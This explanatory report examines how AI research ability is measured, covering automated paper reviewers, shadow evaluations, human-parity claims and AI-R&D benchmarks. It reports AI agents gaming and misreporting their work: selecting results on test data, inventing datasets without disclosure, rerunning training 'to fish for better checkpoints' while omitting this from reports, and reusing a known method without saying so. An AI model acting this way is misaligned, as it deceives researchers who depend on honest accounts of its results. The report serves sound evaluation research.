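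Human reviewers are also inconsistent. Kirgis and colleagues cite two experiments in which the NeurIPS conference sent the same papers to two committees. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have failed in a rerun. A single acceptance is therefore weak evidence even when the reviewers are conscientious.

Lu and colleagues built an Automated Reviewer to grade far more papers. It combines five reviews by a language model into one decision. On papers from after the model's training cutoff, its balanced accuracy was 66%, the same as for human reviewers in the second NeurIPS experiment. Balanced accuracy gives equal weight to accepted and rejected papers. But the Automated Reviewer accepted 52% of the papers that the conference had rejected, compared with 17% for human reviewers. Human reviewers more often turned down papers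 that the conference had accepted, rejecting 52% of them, compared with 17% for the Automated Reviewer.

This difference matters when most papers are poor. Suppose 10 of 100 papers deserve acceptance. At these rates, the Automated Reviewer would accept about 8 of the good papers and 47 of the bad ones, while human reviewers would accept about 5 good papers and 15 bad ones. An acceptance from the Automated Reviewer would be weaker evidence that a paper is good, even though its balanced accuracy is the same as that of human reviewers.

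Nam and colleagues used two automated reviewers for ScientistTwo's papers. One, ScholarPeer, is part of the system. ScientistTwo reads ScholarPeer's criticisms, runs extra experiments and revises the paper. It did not use the other, the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, for revisions. The effect is visible in 49 papers that ScientistTwo wrote on problems from ICML, another leading conference.

| Rounds of revision | ScholarPeer rating (out of 10) | Stanford rating (out of 10) | Stanford acceptance rate |
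|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.2 | 5.6 | 49.0% |
| 1 | 6.9 | 5.8 | 73.5% |
| 2 | 7.6 | 5.7 | 69.4% |

The first round appears to have made the papers somewhat better, since the outside reviewer accepted many more of them. The second round raised only the rating from the reviewer whose criticisms the system was answering. The problems came from human-written papers that ICML had chosen for special presentation. ScholarPeer rates ScientistTwo's papers higher than those, at 7.6 to 6.9, but the Stanford reviewer rates the human papers higher, at 6.1 to 5.7.

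ScholarPeer accepted 91.9% of the papers from ScientistTwo's 86 successes, and the Stanford reviewer accepted 72.1%. Nine human reviewers compared 33 of the papers with human work and rated them equal overall. They preferred ScientistTwo's experiments and slightly preferred the human methods. These 33 papers came from the set's 38 NeurIPS problems, and ScientistTwo produced no paper to compare for the other five. Nam and colleagues acknowledge that the system does not consistently reach the level of the papers that conferences single out.

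These ratings show that ScientistTwo can write what looks like a competent conference paper. They reveal less about how it got its results, because a reviewer who reads only the paper cannot see the experiments that the system left out. Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2026), in *The more you automate, the less you see*, studied this problem in two older systems, The AI Scientist v2 and Agent Laboratory. To avoid contamination, they invented a task in which the systems had to learn a hidden rule for accepting or rejecting strings of coloured shapes.

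Luo and colleagues gave each system's selection step five candidate results, then reversed the candidates' ranking on the test data while leaving the training and validation results unchanged. The selections should not have changed, since test data should play no part in them, but both systems shifted towards the candidates that now did best on the test data. This is a form of p-hacking, which means running many analyses and reporting the one that worked. The systems also sometimes made up synthetic datasets or used only part of the supplied data without mentioning it in their papers.

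Luo and colleagues then asked a language model to detect such flaws. It was right 53.7% of the time, barely better than guessing, when it read only the papers, and 81.5% of the time when it could also read the code and full logs. They want journals to require those logs for research that AI systems do alone.

Nam and colleagues' audit reruns the code, compares it with the written method, and looks for rule-breaking and invented references. Before they added a correction step, the written method failed to match the code in 11 of 50 papers. Afterwards, it matched in all 49 that remained. But a paper can pass all these checks and still report only the experiments with the best results.

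### Shadow evaluations

The best judges of an answer are often people who have spent months on the same question. In what Kirgis and colleagues call a shadow evaluation, an agent tries to answer the main question of an unpublished paper, and the paper's authors grade the result as they would a conference submission.

Kirgis and colleagues used two papers that human teams had submitted to NeurIPS 2026. The first, on personas, is about whether a language model's personality can be split into separate traits that researchers control by changing the model's weights. The second is about TabPFN, a model that makes predictions from tables of data. The task is to design an alarm that sounds when such a model becomes less accurate on new data, but not when the data change harmlessly.

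For each question, the agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 with a general-purpose scaffold called OpenClaw. It had $3,000 to spend on the model, separate credits for GPUs, its own computer and full web access. It could also send drafts to several automated reviewers. The original deadline was five days, but Kirgis and colleagues added a sixth because the agents submitted drafts that fell short of their own standard. The researchers also fixed a software fault and asked for a more readable rewrite, but gave no help with the research.

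The authors gave the personas paper 2 out of 6, a reject, and the TabPFN paper 1 out of 6, a strong reject. The agents had started well, with hypotheses that resembled the authors' early ideas. They then tested those ideas on small synthetic or hand-picked datasets and gave up on the ambitious ones too soon. The personas agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after 5. The TabPFN agent ruled out six approaches in its first 14 hours. With about 110 hours left, it wrote a paper arguing that the model's internal workings offered no useful signal for such an alarm. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed it, called this a "proof by example" fallacy, since a few failed attempts cannot show that every attempt would fail.

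The agents responded to criticism by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, and never started again with a new approach. Their own reviewing tool never recommended acceptance in 15 rounds, and its reviews included many of the objections that the human graders later made. Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. They also lost track of instructions, and both papers exceeded the conference's page limit, which would have led to rejection without review.

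The engineering was much better. The agents repaired faulty GPU environments, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote code to reproduce every result. Most of the 12 collaborators Kirgis and colleagues surveyed beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on errors. The logs showed no sign that the agents had misrepresented results to make a paper more appealing, and the agents dropped attractive claims when the evidence went against them. The graders found a few minor results interesting.

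The graders knew that an AI system had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own way of answering the question. They also co-authored the evaluation, and some members of its core team are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is imminent. Kirgis and colleagues disclose all this and have released the reviews, along with the full logs for the now-public question, so that other experts can judge for themselves.

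Most of the automated reviews were also negative, which gives the low marks some independent support. But the tools reviewed only two papers, both poor, so the results don't show whether they can tell good papers from bad or just reject most papers. One tool, the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, did recommend accepting early drafts. It was also the outside reviewer for ScientistTwo, so the 72.1% acceptance rate for ScientistTwo's papers is weak evidence that specialists would accept them.

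Another objection is that a better scaffold would have produced better research. Two-thirds of the surveyed collaborators thought the scaffold might explain a failure, and some evidence supports this. The fault in OpenClaw forced 14 restarts in the TabPFN run and 5 in the personas run, and the agent lost some of its working context each time. Earlier trials without extended reasoning had produced worse papers, so the setup makes some difference.

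Kirgis and colleagues tested the objection by repeating the TabPFN task with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, the scaffold from the model's developer, OpenAI. The new agent did better at finding a dataset with real changes in it, but its experiments were still too small and it contributed nothing new. It also managed its budget badly, but in the opposite way, spending the full $3,000 in just over two days. A fault specific to OpenClaw is therefore unlikely to explain the poor results. A scaffold built for research might still do better, because Kirgis and colleagues deliberately used general-purpose ones and spent less time adapting Codex than OpenClaw.

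ScientistTwo has such a scaffold, which makes it test several ideas, return to unused ones when the first attempts fail, and answer criticism with new experiments. The shadow agents did all three badly. ScientistTwo's good marks, with Opus 4.8 doing the coding, suggest that such a scaffold can make up for some of a model's poor judgement. But ScientistTwo also had an easier kind of problem, with a published method to improve and a benchmark to show whether each change had worked. Running it on the two shadow questions, with the same authors as graders, would help show how much of the difference comes from the scaffold and how much from the task.

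## What counts as human parity

ScientistTwo's papers matched ordinary conference papers but did not consistently reach the level of the best ones, so whether the system has reached human parity depends on which human papers one picks. Anyone who claims parity makes that choice and four others, often without mentioning them:

- which humans to compare with, such as average members of a field, experts, the best expert, a team, or everything the field has published
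- how much time each side gets
- which tools each side may use
- what the work may cost
- which part of the task earns points

An AI system can match people under one set of choices and fall far short under another, and both results can be correct.

### One experiment, three scores

The last choice makes a large difference in *EurekaBench* (Geng, Wu et al., 2026), a benchmark about explaining puzzling observations. Geng, Wu and colleagues worked with ten scientists to turn 26 partly solved research problems into tasks. Ten are in neuroscience, seven in astrophysics, and the rest in plasma physics, computer science, geophysics and chemistry. In one task, two models' predictions for a planned fusion reactor match on how well the plasma holds its energy but differ by a factor of two on how much power the reactor will produce. The agent has to find out why by running experiments on a simulator.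 It then submits a mechanism, which consists of a written explanation and a program that makes predictions from it.

The predictive accuracy score comes from running that program on held-out data. It is the average of the program's scores on each prediction criterion, which range from 0 to 1.

The scientific insights score measures how much else the mechanism explains, using 306 yes-or-no questions across the benchmark. For a problem about Antarctic ice shelves, for example, one topic is why ice deforms differently when compressed than when stretched. Two model judges, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol, decide whether each insight follows from the mechanism, and they can run extra experiments to check.

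The combined score pools the points from both, on the condition that the mechanism respects the basic assumptions of its field:

Combined score = (P + I) / (n₁ + n₂) if the mechanism passes every constraint test, and 0 if it fails any

P is the total points across the n₁ accuracy criteria, and I is how many of the n₂ insight questions are answered yes.

| | Predictive accuracy | Scientific insights | Problems with a failed constraint | Combined score |
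|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 47.4% | 42.4% | 15 of 26 | 29.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 47.4% | 29.4% | 10 of 26 | 28.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 42.9% | 36.2% | 15 of 26 | 27.3% |
| Human reference | 48.8% | 69.7% | 0 of 26 | 63.7% |

Geng and colleagues write in their abstract that agents surpass human scientists on predictive accuracy, but in their results the two best agents score 1.4 points below the human reference. The main text correctly describes GPT-6 Astra as approaching the reference. A 1.4-point gap over 26 problems is probably too small to rank agents and humans, so "near parity" is a fair description. However, people have only partly solved these problems, so parity here means a modest level of performance.

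On insights, the best agent is 27 points behind, and on the combined score it has less than half the human total. The human combined score is much closer to the insight score than to the accuracy score, which implies that insights carry roughly 70% of the weight. With that weighting and no constraint rule, Fable 5.1 would score about 44%. Roughly 20 of the 34 points between it and the reference therefore come from weaker answers, and the other 14 from broken constraints. GPT-6 Astra loses only about 6 points to the constraint rule, which is how it nearly catches Fable 5.1 despite a much lower insight score. (These figures are approximate because they start from averages over all the problems.)

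Prediction accuracy was a poor guide to insight. When Geng and colleagues compared pairs of agents on the same problem, excluding ties, the agent with the more accurate predictions had the lower insight score in about 40% of comparisons. In one neuroscience task, an agent adjusted the strength of a worm's neural connections until the output matched the target, then presented the adjusted settings as the explanation. In the fusion task, Fable 5.1 identified one of its results as a possible numerical artefact but did not run the test that would have shown whether it was one.

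### A reference that nobody produced in four hours

EurekaBench compares agents with the current state of specialists' published work on each problem. An agent had four hours, one H100 GPU and at most 1,000 steps, and the two best agents cost about $24 per problem. Geng and colleagues did not ask any scientist to attempt the tasks under those limits, so the results cannot show whether an agent does worse than a person in four hours. Most scientists would probably score far below 69.7% in that time, especially outside their own specialty.

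The questions also favour the reference, because the experts wrote them partly from the findings of the same published work and, as in HeurekaBench, discoveries the questions don't cover earn nothing. Geng and colleagues acknowledge this. On two problems, they also gave Fable 5.1 the insight questions in advance. Insights then added 32.5 points more to its combined score on one problem and 15.8 more on the other. Scientists never get such questions in advance, but the gains suggest that the gap comes partly from what the agent was trying to do, not only from its ability.

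Other features of the test inflate the agents' scores. The judges do some of the scientific reasoning when they work out what follows from a mechanism. When Geng and colleagues had the judges assess only the insights that agents had reached during their own experiments, Fable 5.1's score fell from 42.4% to 22.7%. Experts who read some of the submissions thought the judges had been too generous in places. A fusion scientist thought Fable 5.1's work on the reactor problem was better than the other submissions they had reviewed, but closer to a master's student's work than a researcher's. This comparison with humans is in some ways more informative than a percentage of the published record.

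### How the time budget reversed a ranking

Results on RE-Bench, METR's set of engineering problems, could support a claim that either AI systems or human experts were better, depending on the time limit. In 2024, the best AI systems scored four times as high as the experts when each side had two hours, but the experts scored twice as high when each had 32 hours, according to *Technical Performance*, a chapter of a yearly survey by Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI. Wijk, Lin and colleagues (2024), who built the test, found in *RE-Bench* that the experts were slightly ahead at eight hours.

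The agents led at first because they could write and test solutions more than ten times as fast as the experts. The experts needed time to understand the problem but then made better use of additional hours than the agents did.

Wijk and colleagues had experts work for eight hours, and took the best of several attempts to represent a longer budget. The 32-hour human score is thus closer to that of a small group whose best member's result counts than to that of one person working for 32 hours straight. Google DeepMind, which uses RE-Bench to test its own models, divides the 32 hours differently. According to its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), the agent gets 16 attempts of two hours each, and the best one counts. Short attempts suit an agent that starts quickly. Choosing the best one requires a visible score, so in the one task that hides the score from the agent, Google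 DeepMind uses the average instead.

The 2024 ranking is out of date. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro* (February 2026) reports an average score of 1.27 for the model, on a scale where 1 is the score of a solution written by a human expert. Its predecessor scored 1.04. On one task, Gemini 3.1 Pro cut the running time of a training script from 300 seconds to 47, compared with 94 for the human solution. Only 24% of the expert attempts in the original study matched or beat the human-written solutions, so a score of 1 is better than most experts managed in a working day. But a score of 1 is not the experts' 32-hour score, so an average of 1.27 does not by itself show that the model would win the comparison that earlier models lost in 2024.

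The model scored above 1 on RE-Bench, but Google DeepMind still judged it to be below the level at which the company's safety rules call for closer examination. Daniel Kokotajlo and Thomas Larsen, who expect rapid takeoff, also overestimated progress on the test. That made RE-Bench their worst question, relative to other forecasters, in a contest to predict AI progress in 2025, according to AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*.

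### "Half as well as PhDs"

The widely repeated claim that AI agents do research about half as well as people with PhDs comes from Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. Its science chapter puts the best agents at "roughly half of what PhD experts achieve" on end-to-end research tasks, and cites a benchmark called PaperArena, on which the best agent scored 38.8% and the experts 83.5%.

*PaperArena* (Wang, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) contains 784 questions about published AI papers. To answer one, an agent might have to take a result from one paper, find the baseline in a paper it cites, and calculate the percentage improvement. The questions require careful reading and several tools, but they are not end-to-end research tasks, because the agent does not choose a research question or test a hypothesis of its own.

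The human baseline came from three PhD candidates, described as "PhD experts", who could use Google search and GPT-4o. They answered 200 of the questions, while the agents answered all 784. The agent in the comparison ran on Gemini 2.5 Pro, a model from 2025, and answered questions about AI papers correctly a little less than half as often as the candidates did. This result does not support claims about how well agents do research, especially agents at the end of 2026.

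The same chapter of the AI Index has a parity claim that points the other way. It concerns ChemBench, a set of more than 2,700 chemistry questions with known answers. Stanford HAI reports in one place that the best models outperform human chemists on average, and in another that they outperform the best human chemists, which is a much stronger claim. The original paper, by Mirza and colleagues in *Nature Chemistry* (2025), supports a version of the stronger claim. Averaged over the questions, the best models beat the best chemists in the study, although the models failed some basic tasks and were overconfident.

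By contrast, Stanford HAI reports that leading models scored below 20% on ReplicationBench, which tests whether they can reproduce the results of whole astrophysics papers. The two tests cover different fields, chemistry and astrophysics, so the gap does not prove that exam questions are easier for AI than research. But a model can be called "better than the best chemists" even though existing tests leave open whether it can repeat a published study.

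A benchmark with both questions and projects provides more direct evidence. More than 30 researchers wrote questions for it based on their own projects, and GPT-5 scored 60% to 75% on them, depending on the field, according to The Decoder's *New benchmark shows LLMs still can't do real scientific research*. GPT-5 scored 86% on the hardest part of GPQA, a test of difficult graduate-level science questions. Models reached 93% on GPQA in 2025, above an expert baseline of 81.2%, according to the trade publication R&D World, which cites the AI Index.

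The researchers also had the models carry out eight projects, and the scores on questions did not reliably predict the results. Models found the best transition metal complexes, a class of chemical compounds, among millions of candidates despite doing poorly on questions about them, while models that did well on questions about how to synthesise a molecule proposed routes that did not work. The new benchmark has no human baseline, so a score of 60% to 75% might be above or below what a working scientist would get.

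### What became of earlier parity claims

In March 2018 Microsoft researchers announced that their system had reached human parity in translating Chinese news into English. *Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation* (Hassan, Aue and colleagues, 2018) defined parity as no statistically significant difference between the ratings of machine and human translations. Bilingual raters scored one sentence at a time, and by that test the system matched professional translators.

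Two groups re-examined the claim within months. Läubli, Sennrich and Volk (2018) asked professional translators to compare the same translations. The translators had no significant preference on accuracy when they read isolated sentences, but they preferred the human version when they read whole documents. Someone who reads only one sentence cannot see some errors, such as a name translated in two different ways. Toral and colleagues (2018) found that part of the Chinese test text was itself a translation from English, which made it easier to translate back. On text originally written in Chinese, the human translations were better. The Microsoft team had scored a part of the task in which the machine's weaknesses did not appear, though its statistics were correct.

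The finding that language models outperform experts on BrainBench has held up, though it means less than it first seemed to. In *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* (2024), Xiaoliang Luo, Bradley Love and colleagues built the benchmark by taking abstracts of recent neuroscience papers and writing a second version of each with a different result. Language models and 171 neuroscientists then had to pick the real abstract. The models were right 81% of the time and the neuroscientists 63%. Counting only answers from the people who knew most about the topic raised the human figure to 66%.

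Members of the same team then trained a very small language model, with 124 million parameters, on neuroscience papers, and it matched the experts on BrainBench. They also trained a model on the same papers with all the text spelled backwards, and it did about as well. Such models have learned which results tend to follow which methods, which is enough to match experts at this task, but they cannot plan an experiment or hold a conversation. The skill could be useful, for example in deciding which experiments are worth running, but parity on BrainBench is weak evidence of any wider ability to do research.

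ForecastBench, which tests forecasts of real events, sets a higher human standard by comparing AI systems with superforecasters, people with an outstanding record of prediction. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the benchmark, states its conclusion in the title *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The conclusion is tentative partly because the newest systems have only preliminary rankings. The institute expects many of them to finish above the superforecasters on one type of question, those drawn from datasets.

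Research ideas are harder to judge, since nobody can look up whether an idea is good. For *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) had 49 language processing researchers write one idea each and had an AI system write ideas on the same topics. Other researchers, who did not know which ideas came from the AI, rated its ideas as more novel, at 5.6 out of 10 compared with 4.8 for the human ideas. Many people took this as a sign that AI had passed scientists at the most creative part of their job.

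The same three researchers then tested whether the ideas worked. For *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (2025), they recruited 43 researchers, randomly assigned each a human or AI idea, and had them spend about 100 hours carrying it out and writing a short paper. Reviewers rated the finished projects without knowing the source of the ideas. Scores for the AI ideas fell significantly more than scores for the human ideas on every measure, including novelty and effectiveness, and the human ideas moved ahead on several measures. Reviewers can see from a finished project, but not from a proposal, whether the method beat a sensible alternative. The study covered only 43 projects and its AI ideas came from a 2024 model, so it does not show how today's AI ideas would fare. But it is a reason to distrust any parity claim based on ratings of proposals.

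Ratings also depend on the raters' taste. Evans (2026), in *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, collected judgements from 6,749 scientists on AI ideas derived from their own papers. The scientists favoured ideas that resembled their own and cared more about whether an idea was probably true than whether it was new. An AI system could therefore score well with such a panel by proposing plausible, familiar ideas. Automated judges agreed only weakly with the scientists.

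*Society of AI scientists' outputs 'less novel' than human work* (Times Higher Education, November 2026) covers a study of 900 AI agents in 35 laboratories. The agents produced rigorous research, but they still needed human guidance, and AI again fell short of humans on novelty. Si and colleagues' first study had found AI ahead on novelty, but their raters saw only proposals, while this study assessed the resulting research.

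### Standards for human baselines

Many of these problems come from treating the human score as an afterthought. *Human Baselines in Model Evaluations Need Rigor and Transparency* (Wei, Paskov et al., 2025) reviews 115 human baselines and provides a checklist for better ones. Under its checklist, evaluators should decide which population the baseline represents, recruit enough people from it, motivate them properly, and give them the same test as the AI under comparable conditions. They should then report the uncertainty in both the human and AI scores.

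A claim of parity requires more human test-takers than a claim of a large gap. Suppose three people score 75%, 83% and 91% on a test. Their average is 83%, but the standard 95% confidence interval for the population average is about plus or minus 20 points, because three scores give a poor estimate of how much people vary. With 30 people and the same spread, the interval shrinks to about plus or minus 3 points. Three doctoral students may be enough to show that an agent scoring 39% is behind people like them, but they would not be enough to show that an agent scoring 80% had caught up.

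A small sample can make parity easier to claim. Under the definition in the Microsoft translation study, a system reaches parity when evaluators find no significant difference, and they are less likely to find one when they collect fewer judgements. It is sounder to state in advance how large a difference would matter, say 3 points, and claim parity only if the data rule out a larger one.

The meaning of "human" in a parity result depends on who was recruited. A professor of neuroscience is an expert in only a few parts of the field, but BrainBench draws its abstracts from all of it. Evaluators should therefore report what participants know about the particular questions, not just their degrees. Wei and colleagues also want evaluators to report how they found people and whom they excluded, because readers cannot otherwise tell whether the sample resembles the population.

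Incentives are harder to get right in research than in an exam. Si and colleagues paid $300 for each idea and offered $1,000 bonuses for the best five, but most participants came up with their idea on the spot, and they typically ranked it only slightly above the middle of their own past ideas. A researcher with an excellent idea has good reason to save it for a paper. The study therefore compared AI's ideas with researchers' ordinary ones, which are easier to beat than their best.

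An agent and the scientists it is compared with may not work under the same conditions. In one EurekaBench task on worm navigation, GPT-6 Astra found an empty folder where it expected recordings, and reported that nobody had defined the signals it was supposed to explain. It asked for clarification and submitted a file stating that it had established no mechanism. Geng and colleagues count this as a failure to test the target behaviour, and Fable 5.1 did proceed on the same problem by making its own assumptions. But a scientist in that position could have asked a colleague or gone back to the laboratory, so the task may have been harder for the agent than for the scientists whose published work it had to match.

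Time limits need similar care. Nadgir (2026), in *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, found that AI made reproducing published research about twice as fast. The true difference is probably larger, because the time limit cut off a fifth of the attempts by people working alone, making those people look faster than they were. Reporting results at several time budgets, as Wijk and colleagues did for RE-Bench, shows whether a lead grows or disappears with more time. Time horizons go further by using human working time as the unit of measurement.

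Few parity claims include cost. Geng and colleagues list what each agent spent but have no figure for the human reference, and the cost of the published research on a problem would be hard to estimate. Google DeepMind includes cost in one definition of research automation that it uses for safety decisions. A model meets this definition if it can fully automate the work of any Google team focused on improving AI capabilities, at roughly the same total cost.

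## Benchmarks of AI doing AI research

No benchmark covers the whole job of a team that builds AI, and the first ones covered small parts of it. In OpenAI's MLE-bench, agents enter 75 past competitions from Kaggle, a website where data scientists compete to build the best predictive models. The agents earn bronze, silver or gold medals by Kaggle's own thresholds, as *Can LLMs Do Rocket Science?* (2026) explains. The blog post *Can Coding Agents Improve AI Training Algorithms?* (2026) reports that by August 2026, a 35-billion-parameter model trained specifically for such work had scored 71% on a smaller version of the test. In *PaperBench* (2025), agents try to reproduce the experiments in 20 papers from a 2024 machine-learning conference, and a model grades them with rubrics that the papers' authors approved. Agents had some success in April 2025, but that result is too old to be good evidence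 about current models. Neither test requires a new idea, because known methods, applied well, can win a Kaggle medal, and PaperBench agents start with the finished paper. Newer tests require agents to improve on methods that people already use.

### RSI Bench

Scale AI, a company that helps other companies build AI systems, released RSI Bench (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement) on 2 December 2026. About 60 AI researchers contributed its 45 tasks, which cover ten areas of AI development, from choosing training data to making finished models run more efficiently (Yi and Gosai, *Introducing RSI Bench*, 2026).

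In each task, the agent receives code, data, a working baseline method and a script for checking its progress. It has at most 12 H100-hours, the equivalent of running one Nvidia H100 chip for half a day. The agent can change the method, train models and run the script as often as it likes. When it stops or runs out of time, Scale copies the submission into a clean environment and scores it on a hidden test:

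Score = 100 × (s − b) / (m − b)

Here s is the submission's result, b is the baseline's, and m is the best possible. In one task, the baseline solves 11% of the problems. An agent that solves 74% has gained 63 of a possible 89 points, closing 71% of the gap.

Each model attempts every task three times. Scale averages all the attempts, so a lucky one raises the score less than it did in ARIA, which counted only the best of three. A submission worse than the baseline gets a negative score, down to −100.

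GPT-6.2 Astra had the highest average of the 13 models, at 29.7. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 27.4, and GPT-6 Astra, released about a month before its successor, scored 24.9. Grok 4.7 had the lowest score, 4.7, according to the Chinese news site Ifeng. Ifeng misreads the scale when it reports that GPT-6.2 Astra improved on the baselines' performance by 29.7%, because the score is the share of the gap closed. Raising accuracy from 90% to 93% closes 30% of the gap but improves performance by only about 3%. The agent in Scale's example closed 71% of the gap by solving almost seven times as many problems.

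A score of 100 means the theoretical best, such as perfect accuracy or zero error, rather than human parity. Yi and Gosai acknowledge that a perfect score is not always achievable, and they report no human score. An experienced researcher with the same 12 H100-hours might score 20 or 60, so nobody can tell from these results whether GPT-6.2 Astra is behind researchers, level with them or ahead. A similar test, Vals AI's *Vals RSI Index*, includes human results among its reference points.

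The theoretical ceiling matters most for pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict large amounts of text. No model averaged more than 6.2 on the pre-training tasks. Developers usually measure pre-training by loss, which falls as the predictions improve. Loss on ordinary text cannot reach zero, because the next word is not always predictable. If an agent lowered a baseline loss of 3.0 to 2.8, most developers would be very pleased, but the agent would have closed only 6.7% of the gap to a target of zero. To the extent that the pre-training tasks use this kind of target, 6.2 is a better result than it looks.

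Scores are also low partly because of how Scale chose the tasks. It received hundreds of proposals, and reviewers accepted only tasks that were still hard for frontier models. This is sensible for a benchmark that has to last, but it means the average score leaves out the AI research work that agents already do well.

Yi and Gosai conclude that recursive self-improvement has not arrived. They reason that agents would at least need to be proficient at these tasks, each of which is a well-defined problem from the process of building a model. The conclusion is probably right for AI that improves itself without people, but the average score is weak evidence for it because there is no human score to show what counts as proficient. The agents' behaviour is better evidence, since they stopped early, tested the wrong ideas and looked for shortcuts. Agents in the shadow evaluations did some of the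 same things.

It is unclear how long these weaknesses will last. A gain of almost five points between two releases a month apart is fast, but a single gain is not enough to establish a trend.

### Matching a human discovery

In InnovationEval, a benchmark from the research group Epoch AI, agents tried to match the gains from a recent paper they had never seen, so people had already reached the target (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). Each agent had 3,000 GPU-hours, 250 times the limit in RSI Bench.

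The paper, *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues, 2026), introduced self-distillation policy optimization (SDPO). Developers can use this method after pre-training, when a model practises on problems such as coding exercises and a program checks its answers.

The standard method, GRPO, has the model attempt the same problem several times and then makes the better attempts more likely. If a pass scores 1, a failure scores 0, and two of eight attempts pass, the average is 0.25, so each successful attempt gets a credit of 1 − 0.25 = 0.75 and each failed attempt gets −0.25. Every word or symbol in an attempt gets the same credit, so the credit reflects whether the program failed but not which line was wrong. If all eight attempts fail, every credit is zero and the problem adds nothing to training.

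SDPO also uses the error message. After an attempt, the same model sees the problem again together with the feedback, and the method calculates how likely the model now finds each piece of its original answer. The credit for each piece is:

Credit = log(probability with feedback / probability without feedback)

If the model initially gave a symbol a probability of 60% but only 10% after seeing the feedback, the credit is log(0.1/0.6), or about −1.8, and training makes that symbol less likely. A symbol whose probability stays the same gets no credit. In one example, the model wrote a program that listed the numbers from 1 to n, and the feedback was that the list should not include n. The model then gave negative credit to the few symbols responsible for the mistake and left most of the program alone. Because the credit comes from the model's own probabilities, SDPO does not need a stronger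 model to supply corrections.

Hübotter and colleagues tested SDPO on competitive programming problems. An 8-billion-parameter model reached 48.8% accuracy with SDPO, compared with 41.2% for an improved version of GRPO.

Owen and Bye gave the task to Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, without internet access. The agents could succeed with any new training technique that beat a strong existing baseline by as much as SDPO had. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of SDPO's gains on a generous reading, but its method made training much slower. When Owen and Bye compared results at similar training times and counted only the legitimate part of the method, the figure fell to 15%, and even that gain seems to have come from copying earlier methods. Fable 5's technique did not help.

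Both agents inflated their results. When their ideas failed, they repeated nearly identical training runs until one scored higher by chance. If the results of identical runs follow a bell curve, the best of ten will average about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean. The agents' transcripts show they knew this would falsely raise their scores. Fable 5 wrote that its reruns were "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved copies of the model that happened to score well. Its final report mentioned the reruns only in passing, and GPT-5.6 Sol's did not mention them.

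The shadow-evaluation agents behaved better, dropping attractive claims when the evidence went against them. One possible reason is that they had to satisfy reviewers, while the agents in InnovationEval had to beat a score. With so few runs in either study, the difference could also come from chance or from the models. Researchers at a laboratory that used such agents would have to check every result, which would cancel some of the time saved.

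Newer models, whose training data probably included the SDPO paper, came out before Owen and Bye finished their write-up. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO. It searched the starting code for the name "SDPO" but did not mention the method in its report. Fable 5.1 also tried to implement SDPO and gave up after several disappointing experiments. In a separate trial, Owen and Bye gave Fable 5 the paper's text. None of these models matched the published result, so coming up with the idea was only part of the difficulty. ASI-Bench found something similar in other sciences, where agents had more trouble carrying out a method than choosing one.

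SDPO may be especially hard to reproduce. Hübotter and colleagues found that training became much more stable when they updated the teacher more slowly than the student and used a different measure of the distance between the two. A researcher who left out these details might also get poor results at first and drop the idea. But Fable 5 had the paper, so missing details are a less convincing explanation for its results.

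### What one target paper can show

InnovationEval has a clearer standard than RSI Bench, because its 100% mark is the full gain from SDPO, which people achieved. But that is not a typical human score. Papers like this one get published because the idea worked, and teams whose ideas fail rarely publish them. If ten groups of researchers received the same baseline and 3,000 GPU-hours, some of them would probably do no better than GPT-5.6 Sol. The 15% result therefore shouldn't be read as 15% of a human researcher's ability. To measure parity, Epoch AI would have to give the task to several human teams and report the full range of their results.

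Two failures are also consistent with occasional success. If an agent had a 20% chance of making a discovery on this scale, two independent attempts would both fail 64% of the time. That success rate would be valuable to a company that could afford hundreds of attempts, provided it could tell real discoveries from lucky runs. The scores are more informative than the number of failures, since neither agent came close.

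The paper also represents only one kind of AI research. An agent that is poor at inventing training methods might be good at making chips run faster or finding better data. Later models learn about each target paper in training, so Epoch AI will need a supply of papers newer than the models it tests to follow progress. Owen and Bye plan to repeat the exercise with more targets. They describe recent progress as exceptionally fast and think models from a year earlier would have done far worse.

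### Tuning a score or finding a method

An agent can improve its score in ways that don't help elsewhere, such as by tuning settings to one dataset. The important discoveries for recursive self-improvement are methods that still work when someone trains a different or larger model. *MLS-Bench* (Lyu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) is an attempt to separate such methods from narrow improvements, using 140 tasks in 12 areas of machine learning.

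Each task concerns one component of a system, such as the formula that a model is trained to minimise. The agent can edit only that component, and tasks where it could enlarge the model have a size limit. It gets the code for at least three strong human methods. The evaluators test its method in at least three settings and combine the results with a geometric mean, which lowers the score for failing in one setting more than an ordinary average would. For example, scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 have an ordinary average of 0.63 but a geometric mean of 0.43.

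MLS-Bench compares AI agents with the best human method for each task. Those human methods average 42.6 out of 100. The best agent, running on Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 36.0, and Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 34.9. Opus 4.6 outscored the best human methods in two areas, robotics and optimisation.

These agents were at a disadvantage because they could run at most three tests before submitting, while the human methods came out of much longer research. But they also had the code for the best human methods, and copying the right one would have earned roughly the human score. An average below 42.6 therefore means that the agents' supposedly new methods were usually worse than one they had already seen. Only a score clearly above the human one would be good evidence of invention. The models date from spring 2026, and newer ones may have reached such a score.

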